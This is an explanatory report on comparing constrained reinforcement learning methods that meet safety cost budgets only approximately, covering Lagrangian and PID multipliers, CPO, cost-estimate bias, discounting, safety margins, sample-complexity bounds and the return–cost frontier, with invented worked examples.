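# Comparing constrained reinforcement learning methods that meet their safety limits only approximately

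## The problem of comparing returns when budgets are missed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the current state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that rates the immediate result. It picks actions using its policy, π, a function that takes a state and gives a probability for each available action. An episode is one run from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out. The return, J_R, is the total reward in an episode, averaged over many episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest return.

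Constrained reinforcement learning gives the agent a safety cost at each step, in addition to the reward. J_C is the total cost of an episode, averaged over episodes. The designer sets a budget d, also called the cost limit or threshold, which is the largest J_C allowed. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. In one of these tasks, PointGoal1, a small robot earns reward for approaching and reaching a series of goals, and incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends inside a marked hazard. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the budget in the paper's experiments is 25, so the robot may spend up to 2.5 percent of its time in hazards, on average.

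Formally, the setting is a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of such a task: the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the reward. The constrained version adds the cost and the budget, and the problem becomes:

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes this as one of the most popular ways to write a safety requirement. Other formulations limit the cost of each step or the probability of ever entering an unsafe state.

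A policy is feasible if its true expected cost, J_C, is within the budget, d. Its violation, max(0, J_C − d), is the amount by which it exceeds the budget, and its slack, max(0, d − J_C), is the amount of budget left unused. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines the solution as the feasible policy with the highest return, so an infeasible policy is not a solution, however high its return. Trained agents are often infeasible anyway, and anyone comparing them must decide how to count their returns.

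The budget applies to an average, so single episodes may exceed it, sometimes by a lot. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost of 10 meets a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. They found a real case on PointGoal1, where policies trained with Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) had an average cost of 19 over all episodes and 139 over their worst tenth.

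### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator gives three methods the same task and a budget of 25, then measures the policy each one produces. The numbers are invented.

| Method | Return | Cost | Violation | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 24 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 22 | 27 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 17 | 12 | 0 | 13 |

An evaluator who treats the budget as a hard limit excludes B, ranks the rest by return, and concludes that A is best. This reading is the closest to the formal problem. It assumes that exceeding the budget by 2 disqualifies a method just as exceeding it by 200 does, and that the 13 units of budget C left unused have no value. It also assumes that the true costs behind the measured 24 and 27 lie on opposite sides of 25.

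This argument appears in published comparisons. *Safety Modulation* (2025), which proposes an algorithm called SMPO, reports that PPO (an unconstrained algorithm) and CPO each earned higher returns than SMPO on two of three tasks. It then sets both aside for largely violating the cost limit and "thereby failing the goal of safe RL". It accepts SMPO and two other algorithms because they "approximately uphold" the limit. If an evaluator also counted an overspend of 2 as approximately upholding the limit, B would qualify and would win under the rule that was supposed to favour A.

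"B is best" is also reasonable. B earned 2 more than A and exceeded the budget by 2, or 8 percent. Anyone who believes that a unit of excess cost does less harm than a unit of return does good will prefer B. That belief assumes an exchange rate between return and cost, and it assumes that crossing the limit of 25 does no additional harm in itself. Benchmarks give the second assumption some support. Safety Gym does not set a budget, and Ray and colleagues treat it as a hyperparameter, meaning a setting that a person picks. The same policy would pass if they had picked 30.

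The remaining verdict is that nobody can tell from these numbers which method is best, because the three returns come from three different levels of cost. B may lead only because it exceeded the budget. If each extra unit of cost on this task raises return by one unit, B would return about 19 at A's cost of 24 and fall behind A. If each extra unit raises return by only half a unit, B would return about 20.5 and stay ahead. The break-even rate is 2/3, which is B's 2 units of extra return divided by its 3 units of extra cost.

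C's position is even more uncertain. At half a unit of return per unit of cost, using its 13 units of slack would raise its return from 17 to 23.5, ahead of both rivals at the same budget. This comparison treats the three policies as samples of what their methods can do, and assumes that retraining could move each method to a different cost. That assumption may be false, since C's method might fail whenever it goes near a hazard.

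Real results can be harder to interpret than the invented ones. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five algorithms on PointGoal1 with a budget of 25, using three or four training runs per algorithm and 100 episodes per run. Most of the five are Lagrangian methods, which subtract a weighted cost from the reward and adjust the weight during training until the budget is met. Two of these, SAC-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, and another algorithm, FOCOPS, achieved returns of 25.4 to 25.7 at average costs of 47 to 52, about twice the budget. CPO stayed under budget with an average cost of 19, but its return was only 2.9. If the budget is enforced strictly, CPO ranks first even though its robot hardly does the task. Ranking any of the other three above it means accepting about twice the allowed cost.

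In those results, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian can be compared without such a judgement. PPO-Lagrangian earned a return of 10.2 at a cost of 55, while TRPO-Lagrangian earned 25.7 at a cost of 47. PPO-Lagrangian had both the lower return and the higher cost, so it is worse however the two are weighted, at least as far as a handful of runs can show. The judgement is needed only when the method with the higher return also has the higher cost, as is the case for every pair among A, B and C.

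### Which policy, which optimiser, which controller

Part of the disagreement over A, B and C comes from people using one table to answer different questions.

Someone choosing a policy to deploy needs to know its return and whether its true cost is within the limit that applies where it will run. How the policy was produced doesn't matter to them. An operator who has a limit of 25 and gains nothing by staying below it would choose A. An operator whose cost signal represents injuries may well prefer C, which has half of A's cost and 15 percent less return. B is an option only for an operator who can change the limit.

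A researcher who asks which algorithm optimises better wants to know how much return each one achieves at a given cost. For that question, it hardly matters which method hit the budget of 25. C could be the best optimiser of the three but badly tuned to the budget, which the researcher can check by comparing the methods at equal cost.

Which algorithm controls cost better is a separate question, and the returns are not needed to answer it. The designer set a budget of at most 25. A finished 1 below it, B 2 above and C 13 below. Ranked by distance from the budget, A is best, followed by B and then C. If only exceeding the budget counts as an error, A and C tie. Results at a single budget are also weak evidence of control. An algorithm that always ended up at 24, regardless of the budget, would finish 1 below a budget of 25 but 14 above a budget of 10.

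The answers can differ widely in practice. In Tetteh and Fleming's results, CPO came closest to the budget of the five algorithms but had by far the lowest return. Averaging over training runs is sensible when evaluating an algorithm, but it can also hide what matters to someone deploying a policy. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a set limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several runs, but within a single run the agent swung between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. An average over such runs can be close to the budget without matching any policy that someone could use.

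Ray and colleagues acknowledge that different comparison rules suit different situations, but the rule they put first ranks every agent that exceeds the budget below every agent that stays within it.

### Why designers set a budget and not a price

Comparing methods would be simpler if designers fixed a penalty w for each unit of cost and trained an ordinary agent on reward minus w times cost, because a single number would then rank every method. Ray and colleagues argue against doing this, and their reasons directly affect how to interpret a missed budget.

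Their main reason is that a designer knows the level of safety they want but not the penalty coefficient that will produce it. Nobody can work out the right coefficient and check it before training. If it is too low, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too high, the agent may learn nothing. Achiam and colleagues ran into both failures on Ant-Circle, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle and incurs cost for leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. With a coefficient of 1, the robots pursued reward and accumulated massive costs. With a coefficient of 5, they kept costs down but never learned to earn reward.

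A usable coefficient might exist somewhere between 1 and 5, but finding it means training repeatedly. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), who argue for constraints across deep learning in *Position*, give the example of a neural network that has to do without at least half of its parameters. A systematic search for the right coefficient took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can need only one. In another test, they tried the same 20 values as penalty coefficients and as the step sizes that set how fast a Lagrangian method adjusts its weight. None of the coefficients hit the target, but 15 of the step sizes did. They concede that a finer grid might have turned up a coefficient that worked.

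Sometimes no fixed weight on cost selects the method that wins under a hard limit. If the invented methods are scored by return minus w times cost, B scores highest when w is below 1/3 and C when it is above. At exactly 1/3, B and C tie on 13, while A, the winner under the hard limit, gets 12. A designer who searched over values of w would therefore get either a policy that exceeds the budget or one that uses half of it. Ramirez and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in a small optimisation problem, where every fixed coefficient pushes the solution to one extreme or the other.

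Moskovitz and colleagues argue that even the correct Lagrange multiplier does not generally solve the constrained problem. A constrained problem may require a random policy, whereas an ordinary reward-maximising problem always has an optimal policy without randomness. In the invented example, running B with probability 13/15 and C otherwise, chosen afresh before each episode, gives an average cost of exactly 25 and an average return of about 21.3. This mixture stays within the budget and has a higher return than A. With a multiplier of 1/3, however, it scores 13, the same as B or C alone, so an agent that maximises the penalised reward has no reason to prefer it.

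Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed penalty per unit of cost doesn't account for what happens during training, when a robot learning in the real world may do damage even if its final policy avoids hazards. And they think safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A budget marks that point, whereas a fixed penalty rewards an agent as much for cutting cost from 12 to 11 as for cutting it from 27 to 26.

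Critics reply that constraints only move the difficulty of specifying good behaviour into the cost function, which somebody still has to write and where a mistake can produce an unsafe agent. Ray and colleagues answer that techniques for learning rewards from human feedback can also be used to learn costs. They conjecture that a learned rule such as "do not strike a human" will carry over between tasks better than a learned reward would. This is plausible, but they do not test it.

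The saturation argument is the most important one for comparing A, B and C, and it depends on why the budget was set at 25. If 25 is a real saturation point, then C gave up return for nothing, and B does harm that its extra return was never meant to offset. If 25 was just a convenient benchmark setting, B's defenders have a better case. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is often the more natural choice for a soft preference with no clear threshold, since a constraint would set a sharper threshold than the problem warrants. But B's defenders would still have to specify how much extra return justifies a given amount of harm, and designers turned to budgets largely because they could not specify this.

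Ramirez and colleagues add that relaxing a requirement by lowering a penalty coefficient is less accountable than by raising the stated limit, because raising the limit visibly changes the problem, while lowering the coefficient can pass for routine tuning. An evaluator who accepts a cost of 27 against a budget of 25 also relaxes the requirement without visibly changing the problem, unless they announced a tolerance (the size of violation that will count as satisfaction) before seeing the results.

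## What algorithms promise about the budget and why they miss it

An algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning takes the budget d as an input, but the cost of the policy it returns is seldom exactly d and often higher. Training relies on estimates of cost, which can be wrong in ways the training log doesn't show. The guarantees are also weaker than they sound. Some apply only to the average of all the policies produced during training, not to the last one. Others allow a cost of up to d + ε, for a small ε that the user picks in advance.

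### How the Lagrangian method sets its penalty

The Lagrangian method repeats a short loop. It runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and measures the average cost, J_C. It then updates the multiplier λ by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a small positive step size. Finally it improves the policy with a few steps of ordinary reinforcement learning on reward minus λ times cost. With a budget of 25, a measured cost of 35 and η = 0.05, the multiplier rises by 0.5, so cost weighs more in the next policy update. When cost is below the budget, the multiplier falls. The maximum with 0 stops the penalty from turning into a bonus for unsafe behaviour.

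The problem is that λ depends on how far cost has been above or below the budget throughout training, and only slightly on the present cost. To illustrate the consequence with an invented model, suppose that pursuing reward raises cost by 20 at every policy update and that each unit of λ lowers it by 20, so cost holds steady when λ = 1. Training starts at λ = 1 and a cost of 35, with η = 0.05 and a budget of 25.

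| Update | Measured cost | New λ | Cost after the policy update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 1.5 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 1.0 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.5 | 35 |
| 6 | 35 | 1.0 | 35 |

After six updates, the cost and the multiplier λ are back where they started, and the cycle repeats forever. At update 2 the cost is on budget, but λ is still at its peak because it falls only when the cost is below budget, so the cost drops to 15. At update 5 the cost is on budget again, but λ is at its lowest, so the cost climbs to 35. The average cost over the cycle is exactly 25.

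Real training runs show the same pattern. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trained a simulated four-legged robot on DoggoButton1, a Safety Gym task, and saw cost and multiplier swing throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. They recognised the multiplier update as integral control, in which a controller responds to the accumulated error. Badly tuned integral controllers are known for this kind of swing. Platt and Barr had already shown in 1988 that a continuous version of the method follows the equation of a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring, whereas the invented model has no damping. The swings die out if the damping is strong enough, but the damping depends on the curvature of the reward and cost functions, which the designer doesn't control.

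On DoggoGoal2, with a budget of 50, Stooke and colleagues found that increasing the step size η made the swings smaller and shorter until they disappeared, but also lowered returns. With a very large step size, the multiplier jumped between extremes, so the agent had few updates in which it could steadily learn to earn reward. A small η makes the multiplier change slowly, so many policies exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect, yet proofs that the Lagrangian method converges have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, likewise warns that a large step size or starting multiplier may lower reward, while a small one may lead to violations.

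### Damping the swings with PID control

Stooke and colleagues kept the integral term and added two more, a combination that engineers call proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Their multiplier is

λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_C − J_C,prev)).

I is the running total of J_C − d, with a floor at 0, and J_C,prev is the cost at the previous update. The designer sets the three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D. The proportional term raises the penalty as soon as cost exceeds the budget and removes that increase as soon as cost falls back. The derivative term raises the penalty when cost is rising, even if the policy is still within budget, and is zero when cost is falling. With K_P and K_D at zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary Lagrangian method. The integral term is always needed because the proportional term is zero when cost equals the budget, so it cannot by itself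 supply the penalty that holds cost there.

In the invented model, a proportional gain of 0.05 ends the cycle. The first update sets λ to 2 (1.5 from the integral term and 0.5 from the proportional term), and the cost drops from 35 to 15. The second sets λ to 0.5, and the cost returns to 25 and stays there. This exact result depends on the model's numbers, and a real agent responds less predictably. Still, on DoggoGoal2, Stooke and colleagues found that proportional control reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise for all but the smallest integral gains, while returns stayed fairly high over a wide range of settings. On DoggoButton1, adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

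A later comparison was less favorable to the PID method. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) trained a dozen algorithms on nine tasks with a budget of 25, using five runs of each. PID controlled cost somewhat better than the ordinary PPO-Lagrangian. Its average cost over the last 100 rounds of training was within 1.5 of the budget on seven of the nine tasks, against five for PPO-Lagrangian. But on the navigation task PointGoal, PID's return was only 6.4, while PPO-Lagrangian's was 21.8 at a lower cost. Belouadah and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own, and Stooke and colleagues had tuned their gains by hand, so PID's poor return may be due more to its settings than to the method itself.

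These cost figures are also averages over 100 rounds of training, which can hide swings, as Moskovitz and colleagues' averages over several runs did.

### CPO and the approximated step

Achiam and colleagues' CPO is designed to stay within the budget at every update, without waiting for a multiplier to reach the right value. It collects episodes with the current policy, then searches for the policy with the highest predicted return among nearby policies whose predicted cost is at most d. "Nearby" means inside a trust region, a limit on how far the new policy's action probabilities may move from the old ones.

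The prediction starts from an exact identity. For a current policy π and a candidate π′,

J_C(π′) = J_C(π) + (1/(1 − γ)) · E[A_C(s, a)].

The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the extra future cost of taking action a in state s, compared with π's average from that state. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, gives later costs less weight. The expectation E is over the states and actions that π′ would encounter. Those states are unknown until π′ runs, so CPO uses the states that π visited.

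This substitution is one reason an update can exceed the cost budget. Suppose a robot has always driven around a pair of hazards and the update makes it slightly more willing to drive between them. The data contain few states from the gap, so the predicted cost mostly reflects the old route. Keeping π′ close to π limits the error but doesn't remove it.

CPO also simplifies the constraint to make it quick to solve. It treats cost as a linear function of the policy's parameters, although the true function curves. Belouadah and colleagues give the standard bound on this error, which is half a curvature constant times the squared length of the step. Halving the step therefore cuts the worst-case error to a quarter, so small steps are fairly safe. They are least safe at the boundary. When a policy's cost is 24.9 against a budget of 25, an update predicted to bring it to exactly 25 goes over if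 the cost curves upwards even slightly. The policy with the highest return usually sits on the boundary, so a successful CPO run spends much of its time there.

Both approximations also use measured quantities. CPO estimates J_C from a limited batch of episodes and the advantages from a learned model, so an update can satisfy the approximated constraint and still break the real one. This is why Stooke and colleagues describe CPO's guarantee as *near*-constraint satisfaction. The errors go in both directions. In Belouadah and colleagues' runs, CPO's final costs ranged from about 18 to 33 against the budget of 25.

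CSPO, Belouadah and colleagues' own algorithm, uses the straight-line approximation to speed up a Lagrangian method. When the policy is over budget, CSPO adds a correction to λ equal to a fraction of the violation divided by the squared steepness of the cost function. The correction is therefore larger where cost responds less to a change of policy. Belouadah and colleagues use only a fraction because a full correction would be too aggressive when the gradient estimates are noisy. CSPO finished under budget on all nine tasks, but sometimes by a wide margin, with a cost of 7.1 on one task and 4.8 on another.

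### Errors in the cost estimate

Besides measuring episode costs, many algorithms train a critic, a neural network that predicts the future cost of taking a given action in a given state, and update the policy to favor actions with lower predicted costs. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains why the predictions for the actions the policy picks are then too low on average, even when the critic's errors for each action average out to zero. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 25, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 5 too high or 5 too low with equal probability. The policy picks the action with the lower estimate. That estimate is 20 in three cases out of four and 30 in the fourth, so on average the critic predicts 22.5 for an action that costs 25.

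The error can then grow, because critics learn partly from their own predictions. A low estimate for one state lowers the training targets for the states that lead to it. Wu and colleagues expect the problem to be worst in off-policy methods, which reuse data from earlier policies and so have to predict costs for behaviour that the data cover poorly. They tested SAC-Lagrangian, an off-policy method, by comparing the critic's predictions with the average cost of 100 real episodes. The critic severely underestimated costs, and the method satisfied its constraint poorly. This may help explain why SAC-Lagrangian ended at about twice the budget in Tetteh and Fleming's experiments. It can't be the whole explanation, since TRPO-Lagrangian, which doesn't reuse old data, exceeded the budget by a similar amount.

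An error in the cost critic does more damage than the same error in a reward critic. If every reward estimate is too high by the same amount, the ranking of actions is unchanged and the policy still improves. A Lagrangian method, however, compares the cost estimate with a fixed budget. If the budget is 25, the true cost is 26 and the critic predicts 24, the multiplier falls when it should rise, and it keeps falling as long as the estimate stays below 25.

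Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) had this problem with agents that see only camera images, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*. When the researchers set the multiplier from the critic's predictions, the bias was large enough to prevent the agents from learning safe policies, and standard corrections for critic bias didn't help. They used the measured cost of each training episode instead, which worked on most of their tasks. On DoggoGoal1, the cost still finished slightly over the limit until they tripled the multiplier's step size, which also lowered the return.

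### Discounted cost against a total budget

Another error can go unnoticed because every number in the training log looks correct. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually work with discounted sums, in which a cost t steps in the future counts for γ^t of its full value. Budgets are usually totals. A budget of 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps allows an average of 0.025 per step. At γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of that same stream of costs is

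0.025 × (1 − 0.99^1000)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 2.5.

If a program compares the discounted sum of costs with a limit of 25, and the discount factor is 0.99, the agent can incur a cost of 0.25 at every step without exceeding the limit. Over 1,000 steps the total cost is 250, ten times what the designer intended, but the program will log the constraint as satisfied.

Dividing the budget by ten fixes the problem only if the agent spreads its cost evenly over the episode. An agent that spends its first 25 steps in a hazard and then stays clear has a total cost of 25 and a discounted cost of about 22. If it instead spends its last 25 steps there, the total is still 25, but the discounted cost is about 0.001. An agent can therefore meet a discounted budget by postponing its unsafe behaviour, and no single conversion factor prevents this.

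Published methods differ in whether they discount the cost they constrain. Stooke and colleagues write the constrained problem with discounted cost but feed the undiscounted episode cost to their PID controller, which is possible because Safety Gym episodes have a fixed length. Hogewind and colleagues constrain the undiscounted total. Their critic still predicts discounted cost, but this is less harmful because the critic only influences which actions the policy avoids, while the multiplier keeps rising until the measured total comes down. Wu and colleagues constrain discounted cost. OmniSafe has separate discount settings for reward and cost. "Budget 25" can therefore mean different things in different papers, and readers can't tell which meaning applies from the algorithm's name alone.

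### Safety margins and pessimistic estimates

The simplest defence against all these errors is to train on a tighter budget than the actual limit. If a method tends to overshoot by up to 5, a designer who needs a cost of at most 25 can train it with a budget of 20, leaving a safety margin of 5. Stooke and colleagues mention that practical constraints may already include such a margin, and offer this as a reason why some users can accept a small violation in exchange for higher return.

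Wu and colleagues use a margin that grows with the uncertainty of the cost estimate, instead of a fixed one. They train several cost critics that differ only in their random starting weights, and replace the single prediction with the critics' average plus k times their standard deviation. Suppose the budget is 25 and five critics predict 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26. The average is 22 and the standard deviation is about 2.8, so the algorithm treats the cost as 27.7 if k = 2, which is over budget, and as 23.4 if k = 0.5, which is within it. The policy therefore avoids behaviour whose cost is uncertain, and the underestimation disappeared on the tasks that Wu and colleagues show.

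The pessimistic test tends to leave part of the budget unused. If the pessimistic estimate is above the true cost, every policy that passes the pessimistic test also passes the real one, but many good policies fail the pessimistic test, so the algorithm never settles on them. Wu and colleagues reduce this loss by adding a term that keeps the policy close to a local optimum. The agent then gathers more data about that region, the critics' estimates move closer together, and the margin shrinks even though k stays the same.

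LAMBDA, an earlier method that also learns from images, goes further by learning a range of plausible models of the environment, simulating the policy in each, and training its cost critic on the worst result. Hogewind and colleagues observe that LAMBDA ends with a cost below its budget and argue that using the rest of the budget could raise its return. On PointGoal2, their less pessimistic agent kept improving up to 2 million steps and clearly overtook LAMBDA, whose return had levelled off before 1 million. However, they trained their agent for twice as long.

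A results table alone doesn't show why a method finished under budget. A cost of 20 against a budget of 25 could come from a deliberate margin, pessimistic estimates, a fluctuation that happened to end low, or a failure to learn the task. Anyone comparing methods needs to know which budget each one trained on, since aiming for 20 and aiming for 25 are different problems.

### Relaxed and strict feasibility

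Theorists define approximate satisfaction precisely, using a small error ε that the user picks in advance. Under relaxed feasibility, an algorithm must output a policy whose return is within ε of the best feasible return and whose cost is at most d + ε. Strict feasibility keeps the same return condition but requires the cost to be at most d. Both definitions allow the algorithm to fail with a small probability.

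Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how much data each version needs. They studied problems with S states and A actions, in which the learner has a simulator that it can query from any state with any action. They write the constraint as a minimum on a second reward, which is equivalent to a maximum on cost. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of samples is

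relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

When small violations are acceptable, the sample bound is the same as for an ordinary problem with no constraint, so by this measure the budget makes learning no harder. For strict feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer samples in the worst case.

The extra quantity, ζ, is the Slater constant. It measures how far the safest possible policy lies below the budget:

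ζ = d − (the lowest achievable J_C).

If the safest policy has a cost of 5 and the budget is 25, then ζ, the gap between them, is 20. If the budget is 6, ζ is 1. Because the sample bound for the strict version has ζ² in its denominator, that version needs 400 times as many samples at a budget of 6 as at a budget of 25.

Suppose a policy exceeds the budget by x. One way to repair it is to run the safest policy instead in a randomly chosen share x/(x + ζ) of episodes. For an overshoot of 1, that share is about 5 percent if ζ = 20, but half if ζ = 1, and the return may then collapse. When ζ is small, a tiny error in the estimated cost can therefore cause a large loss of return, and the learner needs far more data to make the error small enough.

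Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, removed the simulator, so their learner has to play whole episodes of H steps, as a robot would. It needs about SAH³/ε² episodes under relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) under strict feasibility. The ratio is (H/ζ)². In a problem shaped like the Safety Gym tasks, with 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, ζ can't exceed 25 because cost is never negative, so the ratio is at least 1,600. The bounds describe worst cases in problems with a finite list of states, omit constant factors, and don't cover neural networks, so they shouldn't be taken as a forecast for robots. But they suggest that "at most 25" may be much harder to meet than "at most 25 plus a little", especially when the budget is a small share of the maximum possible cost.

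Theorists adjust the budget in their proofs, as practitioners do in practice. To achieve strict feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues solve the estimated problem with the budget tightened by ε(1 − γ)ζ/20. For relaxed feasibility, they loosen it by 3ε/8. Liu and colleagues also shift the budget in each direction. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), which deals with long-run averages per step, tightens the constraint by εζ/32, and *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) tightens several constraints at once. Theorists derive their margins from proofs, whereas practitioners usually base theirs on experience of how much a method overshoots.

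The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues updates a multiplier much as the Lagrangian method does, but it returns an equal-weight random mixture of all the policies it produced during training. In the invented cycle, the mixture of the six policies has a cost of exactly 25, which meets the budget, while the last policy alone has a cost of 35. The guarantee applies to the mixture, so it does not cover the everyday practice of training a Lagrangian agent and keeping only the final network.

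### Bicriteria approximation

Relaxed feasibility uses the same ε for return and cost, which is convenient for proofs but odd in applications because the two have different units. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) uses a separate error for each. A policy is an (α, β)-additive bicriteria approximation if its return is at least V* − α and its cost is at most d + β, where d is the original budget and V* is the best return of any policy that meets it.

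The definition applies to the two invented methods from the start of the report. Suppose the best feasible return at a budget of 25 is 21.5. Method A, with a return of 20 and a cost of 24, is then a (1.5, 0) approximation, and Method B, with a return of 22 and a cost of 27, is a (0, 2) approximation. Neither pair is better on both counts, so the definition describes the methods but doesn't rank them.

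McMahan accepts a violation to reduce computation time, not because of noisy data, since his algorithm is given a model of the environment. Even with that model, finding the best deterministic policy (one that never randomises) under a single budget is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. With two or more budgets, even finding a deterministic policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard. McMahan's polynomial-time algorithm has a (0, ε) guarantee, meaning that its policy earns at least as much return as the best feasible policy and exceeds the budget by at most ε.

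His algorithm divides the budget among the possible future states and rounds the running costs up to multiples of a small unit. Rounding up could make a feasible policy appear to exceed the budget, so the algorithm loosens the budget slightly to avoid rejecting it, which is where the ε comes from. A larger unit speeds up the computation but allows a larger violation. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no efficient algorithm can improve on this kind of guarantee in general.

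The standard problem has an average-cost budget and allows policies to randomise. McMahan notes that linear programming solves it in polynomial time when the environment is known. A Lagrangian agent that exceeds its average-cost budget does so because of learning and estimation errors, not because the exact answer is too hard to compute.

An allowance can also be relative to the budget. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies budgets that must hold at every moment of an episode, and considers both policies that cost up to B + ε and policies that cost up to B(1 + ε), where B is the budget. At a budget of 25, an additive allowance of 2 and a relative allowance of 8 percent both permit a cost of 27. At a budget of 200, the additive allowance permits 202 and the relative one 216. An evaluator who sets a tolerance for tasks with different budgets must also choose between an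 additive and a relative one.

### Violations that cancel and violations that don't

Guarantees about a whole training run need a way to add up violations, and the choice matters a great deal. Suppose a learner plays two episodes with policies whose expected costs are 15 and 35, against a budget of 25. The usual definition in theoretical work, which Liu and colleagues use for their training bounds, sums the differences first and removes negative totals afterwards:

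max(0, (15 − 25) + (35 − 25)) = 0.

The slack in the first episode cancels the excess in the second. The stricter count removes the negative terms before summing:

max(0, 15 − 25) + max(0, 35 − 25) = 10.

The cancelling count is popular partly because the multiplier update almost proves a bound on it. Each update raises λ by at least η(J_C − d), since the maximum with 0 can only push λ up. Adding up K updates gives

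Σ(J_C − d) ≤ (final λ − initial λ)/η.

If the multiplier λ never exceeds a ceiling U, the net overspend can't exceed U/η, however long training lasts, and the average per update shrinks towards zero. This argument doesn't bound the stricter count, because λ falls during episodes that come in under budget, which offsets the increases from earlier excess. In the invented cycle, λ returns to 1 every six updates and the net overspend is 0, but the stricter count grows by 20 per cycle.

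Whether episodes under the budget should cancel out episodes over it depends on the harm that the cost represents. Cancelling is reasonable for wear on a motor, since a gentle day makes up for a rough one, but not for collisions with people, since a careful episode doesn't undo an earlier collision.

Proofs for the stricter count exist but are more limited. Liu and colleagues report that earlier work produced a learner whose total excess, without cancelling, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, and that a later paper obtained similar results in a linear setting. Slower growth means that the average excess per episode tends to zero, although the total may still rise without limit. For example, if the total grew like the square root of the number of episodes, going from 100 to 10,000 episodes would multiply the total by ten and cut the average to a tenth.

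Stooke and colleagues scored their experiments with the stricter count, adding up only the excess during each training run. Proportional control lowered this score on all four tasks they tested, except at the highest integral gains. The cancelling count can fail to show any such improvement. In the invented model, the plain Lagrangian method swings between 15 and 35 forever, while the version with proportional control goes from 35 to 15 and then settles at 25. The cancelling count gives 0 for both after every full cycle of six updates. The stricter count gives a total of 10 with proportional control, but grows by 20 every six updates without it.

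## How much return extra cost buys

In the opening example, whether B was ahead of A depended on how much more return an extra unit of cost allows. The return–cost frontier gives this rate.

### The return–cost frontier

The frontier V(d) is the highest return that any policy can achieve with a cost of at most d:

V(d) = max J_R(π) over all policies π with J_C(π) ≤ d.

The frontier is a property of the task and doesn't depend on any algorithm. Here is an invented frontier for the task in the opening example, with straight lines between the listed points.

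| Budget d | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(d) | 12.5 | 16.5 | 20 | 23 | 24 | 24 |

The safest policy has a cost of 5, so no policy meets a smaller budget. At a budget of 25, the best return is 21.5. Methods A, B and C all have lower returns than the best possible at their cost. For example, A had a return of 20 at a cost of 24, where the best possible return is 21.2.

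The frontier never falls as the budget grows. Every policy that meets a budget of 20 also meets a budget of 30, so the best return at 30 is at least as high. The frontier is flat beyond 40, because 40 is the cost of the policy an agent would choose with no limit on cost.

The frontier is also concave if policies may randomise, meaning that each extra unit of budget buys no more return than the one before. In the table, a unit buys 0.8 between 5 and 10, then 0.35, 0.3, 0.1 and finally nothing. To see why, take the best policy for a budget of 20 and the best for 30, and toss a fair coin before each episode to decide which one to run. The average cost is at most 25 and the average return is 21.5, so V(25) can't be lower than 21.5. With a biased coin that picks the first policy with probability μ, the same argument gives

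V(μd₁ + (1 − μ)d₂) ≥ μV(d₁) + (1 − μ)V(d₂).

The frontier therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points.

This argument has a gap, because an agent that tosses a coin before each episode has to remember the result, while a policy as defined here depends only on the current state. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, close the gap with occupation measures. A policy's occupation measure is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that the agent spends taking each action in each state. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so averaging two occupation measures also averages their returns and costs. The set of occupation measures is convex, so the average of any two is the occupation measure of some policy that depends only on the current state.

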